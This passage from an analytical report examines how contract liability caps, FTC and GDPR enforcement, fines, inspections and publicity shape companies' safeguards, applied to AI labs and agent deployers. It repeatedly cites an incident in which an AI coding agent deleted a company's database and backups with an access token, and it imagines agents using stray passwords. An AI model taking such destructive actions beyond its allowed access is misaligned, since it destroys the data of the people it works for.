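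The row for Anysphere's claim against Anthropic is the least certain, because a customer that large may well have negotiated its own contract. PocketOS probably had no contract with Anthropic, unless it connected Cursor to its own Anthropic account. Without a contract, it could sue only for negligence or on some similar basis. No liability cap would apply, but American courts are usually reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses caused by negligence, and PocketOS would have to show that the model was at fault, rather than the token, the backups or Cursor's controls.

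These terms are fairly ordinary. Anthropic's consumer terms cap liability at six months' payments or $100, and ConductAtlas found similar caps on 281 platforms. It reports that the cloud host Fly.io also accepts no duty to back up customers' data. The limits are even lower for unfinished products, and labs often release new agent features in that form. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit the company's liability for a beta service to $1,000.

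Anthropic accepts uncapped liability for one legal risk its business customers face. If somebody sues a customer because Claude's output infringes intellectual property, Anthropic will defend the case and pay the judgment, subject to exceptions. Mondaq's *Anthropic joins the party, offers copyright shield to enterprise AI customers* says this followed similar offers by IBM, Google and others. AI companies can therefore accept open-ended liability when it helps them sell to businesses, but Anthropic's published terms contain no such promise for an agent that deletes data or enters somebody else's system. Such an offer would give the lab a direct financial reason to prevent the failure, so it would be a useful sign that deployers' penalties had begun to matter to labs.

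In some cases the customer has to compensate the lab. For example, a business that breaks Anthropic's usage policy must defend Anthropic against any resulting claims by third parties. Anthropic can also suspend a customer whose use of the service breaks the law, so a deployer under investigation could be fined and also lose access to its model.

### What remains of a fine by the time it reaches the lab

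Suppose the CMA fines a retailer £10 million because its agent wrongly refused refunds, and the retailer has paid Anthropic £400,000 over the previous year. To recover anything under the published terms, the retailer would have to show that Anthropic broke the contract and that the fine was a direct loss. Even then it could recover at most £400,000, or 4% of the fine, and the limit would be the same if the fine were £100 million.

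In the formula from the economic analysis, F would be £400,000 for the lab, however large the deployer's penalty was. Courts may reduce even this. In *Safeway Stores v Twigger* (2010), the English Court of Appeal barred a supermarket chain from recovering a competition penalty from the directors and employees it blamed, because the penalty was for the company's own breach. Public policy can also work against suppliers. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. That would help a customer whom a lab had deliberately harmed, but an agent's mistake would rarely count as wilful.

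Lost sales could cost the lab much more. The lab would lose £400,000 of revenue a year if the retailer left, and £200 million a year if 500 similar customers left over the same failure. A customer can also leave without proving a breach. In the PocketOS case, however, Crane was angry mainly at the companies closest to the deletion. Crane urged readers to reconsider Railway but described Claude Opus 4.6 as the best model the industry sells. By the time Railway had recovered the data and changed its product, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Anysphere or Anthropic.

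This separation is weaker when the lab owns the tool. Anysphere's current business agreement lists SpaceXAI, a model developer, as an affiliate, and Cursor is now called Grok Build, according to a notice on the page. If a SpaceXAI model made the same mistake in Cursor today, the lab's corporate group would lose any customers who left. However, the cap on damages covers both companies together.

### How far American law reaches suppliers

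In 2024 the FTC tried to hold an AI supplier, Rytr, responsible for what customers could do with its product, a writing assistant that could produce customer reviews. Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence* explains that the FTC alleged Rytr had supplied the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, a theory that makes companies liable for providing the tools to mislead consumers. The final order, in December 2024, banned Rytr from offering any service that generated reviews or testimonials. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that a tool with legitimate uses should not be illegal just because someone might use it for fraud. He became chairman in January 2025, and the FTC set the order aside that December.

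This theory never suited agent accidents very well, because they are unintended. Nobody at PocketOS wanted to delete the database, whereas people posted Rytr's reviews deliberately. Unauthorised actions by an agent fit better under the FTC's power over unfair practices, which covers substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The agency could use that power against a lab that ran the agent itself, and its current investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI may show whether it will.

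Most of the FTC's AI cases have been about advertising. The agency announced five cases in September 2024, and all but the one against Rytr involved inflated promises. DoNotPay had promoted a "robot lawyer", and three schemes had sold AI-powered online businesses. By August 2025 the FTC had brought six more cases over inflated promises.

| Company | Subject of the disputed claims |
|---|---|
| Evolv Technologies | Weapons detection by security scanners |
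| IntelliVision | Accuracy and lack of bias in face recognition |
| accessiBe | Making websites accessible to disabled people |
| Click Profit | Earnings from AI-assisted online shops |
| Workado | Accuracy in detecting AI-written text |
| Air AI | Earnings from automated sales calls |

Of these eleven cases, only Rytr concerned what the product generated. The rest concerned a mismatch between the seller's claims and the product, which a seller can fix by changing the claims. If the FTC found that Anysphere had exaggerated its guardrails, for example, Anysphere could rewrite the documentation and leave the agent as it was, a level 1 change on the four-level scale. The Evolv settlement went further by letting some school customers cancel their contracts, so the supplier could also lose sales.

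The FTC's stated priorities suggest that this pattern will continue. Ferguson told lawmakers in April 2026 that the agency would pursue deceptive AI claims and AI-facilitated fraud but should not become an overarching AI regulator (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). In earlier testimony, he said that "we address problems as they arise" (The Record, *FTC's Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won't regulate AI until after problems occur*). Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau has "no appetite" for new AI rules, though the agency can still bring individual cases. A proposed FTC policy statement does target AI suppliers, but for secretly distorting their systems' outputs for ideological ends, and it again treats the offence as deceiving consumers about the product.

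When the FTC did act over harm from an AI system in use, it acted against the deployer. In 2023 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security, after false matches led staff to accuse innocent customers of shoplifting. The FTC noted in its complaint that one supplier's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. It treated this as a reason Rite Aid should have tested the system, and did not charge the supplier.

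The EU's new Product Liability Directive will give European consumers a more direct claim. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person harmed by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving negligence, and the manufacturer cannot exclude that liability by contract. However, the directive compensates only individuals, and it covers the loss of data only if they don't use that data professionally. A consumer whose agent erased family photographs could have a claim, but a company in PocketOS's position would not.

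### Two earlier laws that reached contractors

Since 2018, the EU's GDPR has allowed regulators to fine either the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, or the processor, a supplier that handles the data on the controller's behalf. Article 28 requires a contract between them that obliges the processor to follow documented instructions, keep the data secure and submit to audits. Under Article 82, a victim can claim the whole loss from a processor that broke its own duties or acted against the controller's instructions, and whichever company pays can recover the other's share.

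If a lab hosts an agent that handles a hospital's records, and the agent copies them against the hospital's instructions, a patient could argue that the lab is liable under Article 82. A court would first have to decide whether the agent's action counts as the lab's, and that question is far from settled.

Data processing contracts became common much faster than penalties on processors did. Railway offers customers a standard agreement that they sign through a self-service link. The customer gets the contract that Article 28 of the GDPR requires, but has little chance to negotiate for a particular safeguard. Britain's data protection authority first fined a processor under the GDPR rules in March 2025, almost seven years after they took effect. It fined Advanced Computer Software Group, a supplier to the National Health Service, £3.07 million. The fine concerned a specific missing safeguard,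 as hackers had entered through an account without multi-factor authentication.

American health-privacy law changed in a similar way. A 2013 federal rule made contractors that handle patient data, and their subcontractors, directly liable for security breaches. Previously they had mostly answered to the hospital or insurer that hired them. In 2016, Catholic Health Care Services of the Archdiocese of Philadelphia became the first such contractor to settle, paying $650,000 after somebody stole an unencrypted iPhone holding nursing-home residents' data. The contractor also had to analyse its risks and adopt security policies under federal monitoring.

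Some suppliers avoid these duties by refusing the data. Anysphere's terms forbid customers from submitting information covered by the main US health-privacy law, the payment card industry's security standard or a federal law on financial privacy. ConductAtlas considers this unusual for the industry. The ban protects patients if customers obey it, but it doesn't stop an agent from reading a medical file it comes across while working.

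The two laws probably led some contractors to improve their security, since both impose security duties, but the most visible and widespread response was new standard contracts. Making labs directly liable would probably produce the same kind of contracts first, and changes to systems later, where a regulator had penalised the lack of a specific control.

### What suppliers changed after agents caused damage

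Within days of the PocketOS incident, Railway began delaying deletions through its programming interface by 48 hours, as it already did on its dashboard. It now delays the deletion of backups too. Railway's staff confirmed the grace period to a customer who asked about protection for backups in sungkhum's thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* The delay is at least level 2, and a published test could raise it to level 3. The delay would also stop a careless person or a different company's agent from causing the same permanent loss.

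Publicity seems to have been the main cause of the change, which no regulator had ordered. Eleven days before PocketOS lost its data, another customer had lost a volume through the same interface. In that customer's support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Railway therefore knew about the gap and already had a remedy in the dashboard, but extended it only after Crane's post had spread widely.

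Other suppliers have changed their software or their contracts. Prisma, which makes database tools, changed its software to refuse the most destructive commands from agents until a person consents. Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database* argues that this isn't enough and that a system should make the catastrophic action impossible to start. Vercel, a cloud platform, rewrote its contract. Its *Updates to legal terms* says the new wording clarifies who is responsible when an AI tool, whether Vercel's or someone else's, acts on a customer's account.

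Contract terms can also make a safeguard possible. For models that Anthropic designates as "Covered Models", its service terms let it keep and review customers' data for safety, even if it had promised a customer not to retain any. Without such access, a lab is unlikely to notice that its model is deleting databases at many companies at once. But the clause doesn't require Anthropic to review the data while the agent is working, and a review the next morning would have been too late to help PocketOS.

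## Statistical studies: do fines and inspections reduce harm?

Railway extended its deletion delay after one widely read post, but one case is not enough to tell how companies usually respond or what a penalty would have added. Statistical studies compare many companies, often with a method called difference-in-differences. A researcher measures how much one group changed after an event, then subtracts the change over the same period in a similar group that the event did not affect. If breaches fell by 30% among European firms and by 10% among comparable American ones, the researcher attributes the extra 20 percentage points to the event in Europe.

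Most studies of data protection measure the effect of a new law, which brings new duties, legal advice, press coverage and the threat of a fine all at once. Comparing firms inside and outside the law's reach measures the combined effect of these changes. A forecast about penalties requires a narrower measure, which is how behaviour changes when the law stays the same and an authority punishes somebody or becomes more likely to.

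### What companies did when the GDPR took effect

Cloud-computing records give the best evidence that a data protection law changed companies' systems as well as their documents. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used a global cloud provider's records of tens of thousands of firms from 2015 to 2021. Two years after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, EU firms stored 26% less data than comparable US firms and used 15% less computing. Because the provider measured actual use, changes in paperwork alone could not have produced these results. Storing less data also reduces the amount that thieves can steal.

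The change raised firms' total production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%, even though they behaved as if data had become 22% more expensive. The study's main weakness for this question is that it excludes multinationals, the companies most like frontier labs. It also measures only how much data firms kept, so it doesn't show whether they deleted the sensitive part.

*Regulating data* (Motoki and Pinto, 2025) examined whether the GDPR reduced data breaches at US firms. The sample was 1,013 firms, according to a summary by the University of East Anglia. The study compared firms that were exposed to the GDPR because they handled Europeans' data with healthcare, banking and insurance firms, which already worked under stricter rules. After the GDPR took effect, the exposed firms invested more than the others and became less likely to report a data breach, a difference of about ten fewer breaches a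 year.

The fall in reported breaches could mean fewer breaches or only fewer reports. If ten more firms a year had kept a breach quiet, the figures would look the same. Exposed firms also had a stronger motive to stay silent, since Motoki and Pinto found that announcing a breach could lower an exposed firm's share price by up to 5.3% more than an unexposed firm's. The fall was mainly in hacking and malware, which fits their explanation that firms spent more on security, but firms can hide hacks too. And if hackers turned to hospitals and banks, which are in the comparison group, for unrelated reasons in those years, the exposed firms would look safer without having improved.

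*The Effects of Privacy Regulation on the Supply of Stolen Data* (Frailey, 2024) counts the stolen data that criminals trade online instead of relying on companies' reports, using 2017 to 2023 data from the security company SpyCloud. After the GDPR took effect, the number of traded breaches from regulated countries fell by about 60% relative to other countries. However, the total number of stolen records did not detectably change, because the average package of data grew by nearly 70%. Frailey's explanation is that small targets were no longer worth the effort, so large ones made up more of the remaining thefts.

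The 60% estimate is uncertain. It falls to 48% when Frailey leaves out the pandemic years, and to 10% in an alternative calculation that Frailey considers unreliable because most countries had no breaches in most quarters. The data also omit anything that never reached the market. A company that pays a ransom may keep its data off the market, so if the GDPR made victims more willing to pay, trading would have fallen without any improvement in security.

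Breaches probably fell, but nobody has established by how much. The number of records did not change, which matters for AI agents too, because a lab could halve its incidents by fixing the small ones without reducing the total damage.

Kesari (2024) measured harm using victims' reports of identity theft in an FTC database going back to 2000, and compared American states as they adopted different breach notification laws. Basic disclosure requirements and a right for victims to sue had small effects, while a duty to notify state regulators reduced identity-theft reports by about 10%. The obvious explanation is that a regulator can act on a notification more easily than a customer can, but the study compared laws and did not examine what regulators did with the information. Identity theft also has many causes besides company breaches.

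Laws that require companies to notify customers of privacy breaches may have led companies to make real improvements. *Privacy breaches and the effect of customer notification* (2024) found that firms subject to these laws were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls.

### One law, sixteen budgets

The effect of enforcement is easier to isolate in Germany, because every state applies the same GDPR but funds its own data protection authority. *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability* (Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato, 2024) uses this setup to study two duties. A company's privacy policy must disclose a list of facts about its use of data, and it must do so in plain language. An official can quickly check whether the policy discloses the listed facts, but has to use judgement to decide whether the language is plain.

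The paper models this as a game in which an inspection is more likely to catch a missing disclosure than bad writing. A regulator short of money can check only one of the two. The model predicts that companies will mostly satisfy the disclosure duty and neglect readability, and that a better-funded regulator will improve readability without increasing disclosure. This is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's result that effort goes to whatever the employer can measure.

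More than 585,000 policies from about 75,000 German firms, dated 2014 to 2021, fit the prediction. After the GDPR, the number of topics that policies covered rose by about 50%, and a weighted count of the words devoted to disclosure rose by about 80%. Readability hardly moved. Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer (2025), in *Effective Regulation and Firm Compliance*, measured it with a standard formula:

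readability = 180 − average words per sentence − 58.5 × average syllables per word

The average readability score was 36.4 before the GDPR and 3% to 4% lower afterwards, equivalent to adding about one word to every sentence. Of 33 readability formulas, 22 showed a decline and seven showed an improvement. Fewer than 30% of the policies would have passed if Germany had applied the minimum score that Texas sets for insurance contracts.

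Readability fell less where the regulator had a larger budget and in industries that Britain's data protection authority had often investigated. So under the same law, companies complied more with the vague duty where they had more reason to expect a check.

The evidence is limited because states did not receive their budgets at random, and the simple ranking of states doesn't match the finding very well. Readability fell most in Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, in the northeast, and least in Rhineland-Palatinate, in the southwest, although northeastern authorities generally had more money per resident. The result therefore depends on the statistical model, which uses budgets per firm and their changes over time. The study also measures how readable a document is, so even a much clearer policy would be only level 1 on the four-level scale.

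A comparison of website tracking in ten jurisdictions suggests that enforcement affects products too. Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* reports that Brazil, India, Singapore, South Korea and South Africa require consent for tracking cookies, much as the GDPR does, but their tracking levels were closer to those of places that allow tracking until the user objects. Tracking was much lower in Germany and Spain, the only jurisdictions the researchers classed as high-enforcement. But two countries are a small group, and German regulators have been active since the 1970s, so German companies may differ in other ways.

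Lukic, Miller and Skiera followed 718 websites and found that tracking increased on sites subject to the GDPR, but less than on other sites. A summary from Goethe University Frankfurt suggests only that fines "might have played a role". Tests of particular websites before and after cookie-banner fines can better separate the effect of fines from that of the law itself.

What companies are fined for affects what they have to repair. *Investigating GDPR Fines in the Light of Data Flows* (Saemann, Theis and colleagues, 2022) classified 856 fines from July 2018 to September 2021. It found organisational problems, such as having no policy or not following it, in 601 cases and technical problems in 314, with some cases in both groups. Poorly managed access to data was a common cause of unintended disclosure, and it also allows an AI agent to do damage with a password it shouldn't have.

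If authorities treat AI agents the same way, most fines will concern organisational failings, which a company can often address with paperwork. However, the study doesn't follow companies after they paid, and it classifies fines from short case summaries. Its totals also depend on a few cases, with fines against Amazon and WhatsApp making up more than half of the €1.8 billion. Amazon was contesting its fine.

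### Hospitals that bought security technology

Even buying security technology may achieve little. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst and colleagues, 2017) matched more than 5,000 American hospitals with 938 data breaches between 2005 and 2013. The study distinguished substantive adoption, in which a hospital builds security technology into its daily work, from symbolic adoption, in which it buys the technology mainly to look responsible.

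More security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. It was less effective in hospitals that the model classed as symbolic adopters, which tended to be smaller, for-profit and non-academic.

Angst and colleagues inferred symbolic adoption from such characteristics without observing hospital staff at work, so the label may partly reflect small budgets or a shortage of specialists. Better technology can also reveal breaches that a hospital would otherwise have missed. Frailey cites earlier research that linked encryption to more reports of lost data. The study by Angst and colleagues doesn't measure penalties, but a lab could adopt live monitoring symbolically too, by installing the software and leaving its alerts unread.

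### Inspections, publicity and fines in other industries

The evidence about enforcement is better in workplace safety, because injuries are common and inspectors visit thousands of similar sites. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California firms in high-injury industries, which the regulator had chosen at random for inspection, each with a similar firm it had not inspected.

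Injuries fell by 9.5% after an inspection, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The study found no loss of jobs or sales. The injury data come from workers' compensation claims, so they don't depend on what inspectors chose to record. An employer could discourage claims, but that would be harder for serious injuries, which account for much of the cost.

In a review with the same title, the US Department of Labor rates the causal evidence as moderate. The researchers didn't have the list from which the regulator drew its random sample, so they had to construct their own comparison group. The study also cannot separate the effect of a fine from the effect of the rest of an inspection. An inspector points out hazards, orders repairs and may return, and any of these could have prevented the injuries. For AI labs, the finding supports examining the system more clearly than fining the company.

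*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) isolates the effect of publicity. In 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about penalties of at least $40,000, without announcing that threshold. A company with a $41,000 penalty should be much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but the first was more likely to appear in the local newspaper. Comparing the two therefore holds the law and the size of the fine nearly constant.

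OSHA did not strictly follow its rule for issuing press releases, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of one by only 24 percentage points. Later inspections of other sites in the same sector within five kilometres found an average of 0.40 fewer violations. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 implies that a press release reduced violations by about 1.7 per inspection, compared with an average of 2.3. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 0.4 to 2.9. Within 50 kilometres, the reduction was about 0.7. Johnson calculates that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to achieve the same reduction in violations as one press release.

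This is general deterrence, or spillover, in which a penalty on one company changes the behaviour of others. The evidence here is weaker for specific deterrence, the effect on the penalised company itself. In Johnson's data, the publicised companies had fewer violations at later inspections. When Johnson left out inspections that followed a complaint, a referral or an accident, the estimated reduction halved and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

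The neighbours reduced their violations by as much for rules the publicised company had not broken as for rules it had. If this carried over to AI agents, it would be encouraging for safety, since a lab might respond to a rival's database breach by checking its agents' payment permissions too. But the effect depended on unions. A press release reduced violations within ten kilometres by about 1.8 where unions were common, and had almost no effect where they were rare. Johnson concludes that employers feared costly reactions from their staff.

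Johnson could see violations only at sites that OSHA inspected, so the comparison could mislead if a press release changed which sites were inspected. Penalties from scheduled inspections, which don't follow an accident or complaint, fell by a similar amount, though that estimate is less certain. Injuries also fell.

A fine on one company can also change how others behave. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. One additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year, and nearly all of the reduction came from mills that had not been fined. Those mills apparently took the fine as a sign that their regulator had become stricter. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

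The result may overstate the effect of a fine, because a state that fines one mill may be increasing its inspections or warning other mills at the same time. Even so, the result is hard to explain if fines affect only the company that pays. It is also a reason to give warning letters less weight in a forecast.

A law can affect companies it does not cover, even without a fine. Peukert, Bechtold and Batikas followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that the sites reduced their connections to outside technology providers after the GDPR took effect. Sites for audiences outside the EU did so too, although the law did not bind them. Perhaps they shared software with European sites or expected similar laws at home. A lab that builds one agent for every market would likewise have reason to apply a European requirement everywhere.

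Small penalties can make behaviour worse. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports an experiment at ten Israeli day-care centres where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six centres introduced a fine of ten shekels, about $3 at the time, and the other four did not. Late arrivals at the six roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres removed the fine. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting seem to have concluded that they could pay for the extra time.

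The study covered only ten centres, and its findings about parents may not apply to companies. Guilt restrains companies less, so a small fine is more likely to have no effect on them than to make their behaviour worse. That second risk is greater inside a lab, where engineers may regard a safeguard as an obligation until a manager can compare its cost with a $1 million penalty. Companies do make such comparisons, and Watson notes in work on surprise OSHA inspections that some would rather risk fines than bear the burden of compliance.

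### A few labs and rare accidents

Researchers cannot repeat these designs on frontier labs, because there are too few labs and serious accidents are too rare. In the earlier example, we assumed that a safeguard would reduce a lab's yearly chance of a punishable incident from 10% to 4%. Suppose that six labs adopt it and have no incidents for two years. The chance of this is 61% if the safeguard works as assumed (0.96¹²) and 28% if it does nothing (0.9¹²). Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should now be 68% confident that the safeguard works.

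The table shows how long six labs would have to operate before researchers could expect to detect a 60% reduction. The calculation uses the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect) and treats each lab's year as independent.

| Yearly chance of an incident, without and with the safeguard | Lab-years needed in each condition | Years for six labs in each condition |
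|---|---|---|
| 30% and 12% | About 80 | 13 |
| 10% and 4% | About 280 | 47 |
| 1% and 0.4% | About 3,000 | 500 |

Levine and colleagues had 5,593 firm-years, and injuries happened often. Studies of vehicle recalls also have large samples, since thousands of copies of the same car are on the road. Studies of data protection can have too few cases even when they cover a few dozen countries. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) compared websites in countries whose authorities acted by the end of 2018 with websites in countries that acted later. Visits fell in both groups, and the effects were similar after 18 months. The paper does not treat this as evidence about enforcement, partly because too few countries went without enforcement for long enough.

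Spillover makes the comparison even harder. If a regulator fined one of six labs and all six then halved their incidents, comparing the fined lab with the other five would show no effect. Johnson could compare sites near companies just above the cutoff with sites near companies just below it, but every frontier lab would learn of a fine the same day. Labs also change their models and run more agents every few months, so simply comparing one year with the next would not separate the effect of enforcement from that of everything else that changed.

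The size of Johnson's effect is also unlikely to carry over to AI labs. OSHA's press releases told people about violations they would otherwise probably never have heard of. A serious failure by a frontier lab is news before any authority acts, so a later penalty adds less publicity. But skilled AI researchers are hard to replace, so if they object to how their employer runs its agents, they have some of the power that unions had in Johnson's study.

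Researchers can get larger samples by measuring something that happens before the accident. Murciano-Goroff (2019) collected the dates on which 213,810 companies updated their web server software, and found that companies with older software were more likely to suffer a breach. Outsiders can therefore use old software as a warning sign, without waiting for a theft or trusting the company to report one.

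The equivalent for an AI agent is the kind of test that level 3 requires. If the agent used a stray password in 100 of 1,000 trials before a penalty and in 40 of 1,000 afterwards, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, even with only one lab. The test would show that the safeguard had improved, but not that the penalty caused the improvement. A lab's own count of blocked actions could supply even more data, but it would depend on what the lab chose to log, so it would be open to the same doubt as the fall in reported breaches.

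## Tests of products before and after enforcement

Researchers, reporters and officials have been able to compare some products before and after an authority acted, because anyone can open a website or a public chatbot and record what it does. This is much harder with an agent that runs on a company's own computers. The largest samples are of cookie banners. The few AI cases concern chatbots, not agents that act by themselves, but the two best-documented ones involve frontier labs, OpenAI and xAI.

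The cases allow a rough test of the idea that a company changes its product fastest when the authority asks for a specific, visible feature and blocks the service until the company adds it. Anyone can see whether a site has a button for refusing cookies. A filter against harmful images is much harder to check, because it may stop one request and let the next one through.

### Cookie banners after the French fines

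Under EU law, a website needs a visitor's consent before it stores cookies for advertising or analytics. Early consent banners made it easy to accept and hard to refuse. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) examined the consent pop-ups on 680 popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met minimal legal requirements. In the paper's experiment with 40 people, removing the refusal button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, so a site that earned money from targeted advertising had a good reason to leave the button out.

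On 6 January 2022, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, announced that it had fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million. The CNIL found that facebook.com, google.fr and youtube.com made it harder to refuse cookies than to accept them (CNIL, *Cookies*, 2022). The companies had three months to fix this, after which they would pay €100,000 for each day of delay (DLA Piper, *France cookies new record sanctions for tech giants*, 2022).

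The daily penalty was small for Google. A full year of it would have totaled €36.5 million, less than a quarter of the fine. But Google had already been fined €100 million in December 2020 over similar practices, according to DW's *France fines Google, Facebook over cookies* (2022), so it had reason to expect a third fine if it did nothing.

Google announced a new banner on 21 April 2022, 16 weeks after the decision, and introduced it across the EU. Meta, Facebook's owner, made similar changes outside France. Both responses are level 2 on the four-level scale because anyone could see the new button.

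Other websites also began to let visitors reject cookies. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries at 25 points between September 2018 and September 2024. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share offering a way to reject cookies rose from 2.9% to 30.7%. One of the two largest increases came in 2022, when 16% more sites in France had complied by March and a further 22% by September.

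*Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) cites a rise in the share of banners with both buttons on the first page, from 15% in 2021 to 48% in 2022, and considers it a likely result of the French fines.

The timing in France is the best evidence that the fines mattered. The CNIL published its recommendation on cookies in January 2020, and the grace period for following it ended in March 2021, but Dimova and colleagues found no similar increase after either date. French sites already knew what the CNIL wanted, and many of them acted only after it had imposed fines.

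Sites also faced other pressures, including formal notices that the CNIL had sent to more than 90 organisations before the fines, according to Data Protection Report's *Rejecting cookies should be as easy as accepting cookies* (2022). The French sample is small, with 81 sites that had a banner throughout. The automated tool found only about half of the banners that researchers found by hand, and it also counted reject options on a second screen, which is less than the CNIL demanded. Toubiana, a co-author, works for the CNIL. None of this easily explains why the increase came just after the fines, but it makes the size of their effect uncertain. A slightly larger increase occurred across Europe in 2024, and its main cause is unclear.

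The threat of a fine is sometimes enough to change a product. In May 2021, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints against 500 websites that used banners from the supplier OneTrust. It had already sent the owners specific demands, addressed to them by name and backed by a possible penalty. By August, 42% of the sites had fixed the problems.

### Countries and suppliers

Dimova and colleagues also compared countries, using a public wiki of data protection cases. These six show how loosely enforcement and results matched:

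| Country | Cookie cases | Total fines | Banners with a reject option, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 15 | None recorded | 60.6% |
| Spain | 74 | €37.0 million | 43.2% |
| Slovakia | None recorded | None recorded | 42.7% |
| France | 43 | €645.3 million | 42.0% |
| Poland | 2 | €40,000 | 20.3% |
| Lithuania | None recorded | None recorded | 14.1% |

Across the countries compared, compliance had a correlation of 0.42 with the number of cases and 0.62 with whether the authority had published guidance. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in compliance each accounts for, about 18% for cases and 38% for guidance.

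This seems to conflict with what happened in France, where guidance alone achieved little. But authorities that publish guidance may also be more active in other ways, and a site in Slovakia may respond to a French fine. The most likely explanation is that websites learned from the guidance what to build, and built it because of the fines.

Suppliers responded much less than websites did. Many sites get their banner from a consent management platform, a company that provides a default design that the site can alter. The platform's relationship to the site resembles a lab's relationship to a deployer. Dimova and colleagues expected regulatory pressure to move suppliers towards compliant designs, but found little sign that it had. In 2024, 55% of sites using the supplier Cookiebot had a reject option, compared with 49% for OneTrust, 13% for Cookies Consent and 27% for sites without a recognised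 supplier.

Compliance rose similarly at sites with and without a supplier, so Dimova and colleagues credit the site owners with most of the improvement. This fits Tsoy's model of labs and their customers, since authorities had usually acted against the owners.

### Did the tracking stop?

*Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula and colleagues, 2024) tested whether websites respect a visitor's refusal of cookies, which Dimova and colleagues did not test. It covered about 97,000 websites popular in the EU and found that 65.4% of those offering a way to reject cookies probably collected data anyway after a visitor had refused.

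In September 2025, the CNIL fined the fashion retailer Shein €150 million for this kind of failure. The CNIL tested the site's button for refusing all cookies and found that the site kept placing them after visitors clicked it. Someone who checked only the screen would have put Shein at level 2.

On the same day, the CNIL announced a €325 million fine on Google for showing adverts among people's Gmail messages and placing cookies when people created Google accounts, both without valid consent. Google had fixed the banner that the CNIL complained about in 2022, but it had not fixed every other screen where it asked for consent.

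Some websites also moved to designs that no authority had yet ruled on. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* concludes that most sites comply quickly after a ruling against a specific design, but that questionable designs can spread where there is no ruling. It found cookie paywalls, which typically make visitors choose between tracking and a fee, on 6.3% of EU websites, compared with 0.7% in the first study of them. The two samples differ, so the true growth may be smaller.

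This suggests that very narrow orders could leave AI agents able to cause similar harm. A company ordered to make its agent ask before deleting a database could comply fully and still let the agent overwrite one without asking.

### Italy's actions against AI chatbots

ChatGPT had a data breach on 20 March 2023. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily prohibited OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI closed the service there. On 11 April, the Garante listed what the company had to do. These dates come from a judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the civil court in Rome.

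OpenAI reopened ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the prohibition. It required Italian users to confirm that they were at least 18, or at least 13 with a parent's consent. It also gave people more information about how it trained its models and added a form that Europeans could use to object to training on their data. The information is level 1, while the age screen and the form are level 2. The age screen was not a strong safeguard, because a child could still lie about their age.

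The Garante had also ordered OpenAI to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May 2023, a deadline that fell after the service had returned. It later accused the company of not doing so. If that accusation was right, OpenAI met the demands it had to meet to restore service in Italy but neglected this later one.

The Garante also accused OpenAI of failing to report the breach, show a legal basis for training its models, inform users properly and verify their ages. It announced a €15 million fine in December 2024 (ABC News, *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*).

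On 18 March 2026, the Rome court annulled the €15 million fine because Ireland's authority had become responsible for OpenAI in February 2024, after recognising the company's Irish subsidiary. The Garante should then have transferred the case. The judge did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. Losing Italian users for four weeks led OpenAI to change the product, while the fine cost it little more than legal expenses and a financial guarantee.

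The case of Replika, a companion chatbot made by the American company Luka, shows how little a new age check may achieve. The Garante blocked Replika in February 2023, when the app had no age check, and Luka then added one. The Garante tested the new check, found several defects, and fined Luka €5 million in 2025. Replika therefore reached level 2 but failed the test for level 3.

In July 2026, the Garante fined the company behind Character.AI, another chatbot service, €158,000 for inadequate protection of minors, according to PYMNTS's *Italy Penalizes Character.AI Owner Over Child Safety and Privacy Controls* (2026), which cites Reuters. In October 2025, after American families sued it, Character.AI had announced that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. This was its largest known change, and the lawsuits are a better explanation for it than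 the later fine.

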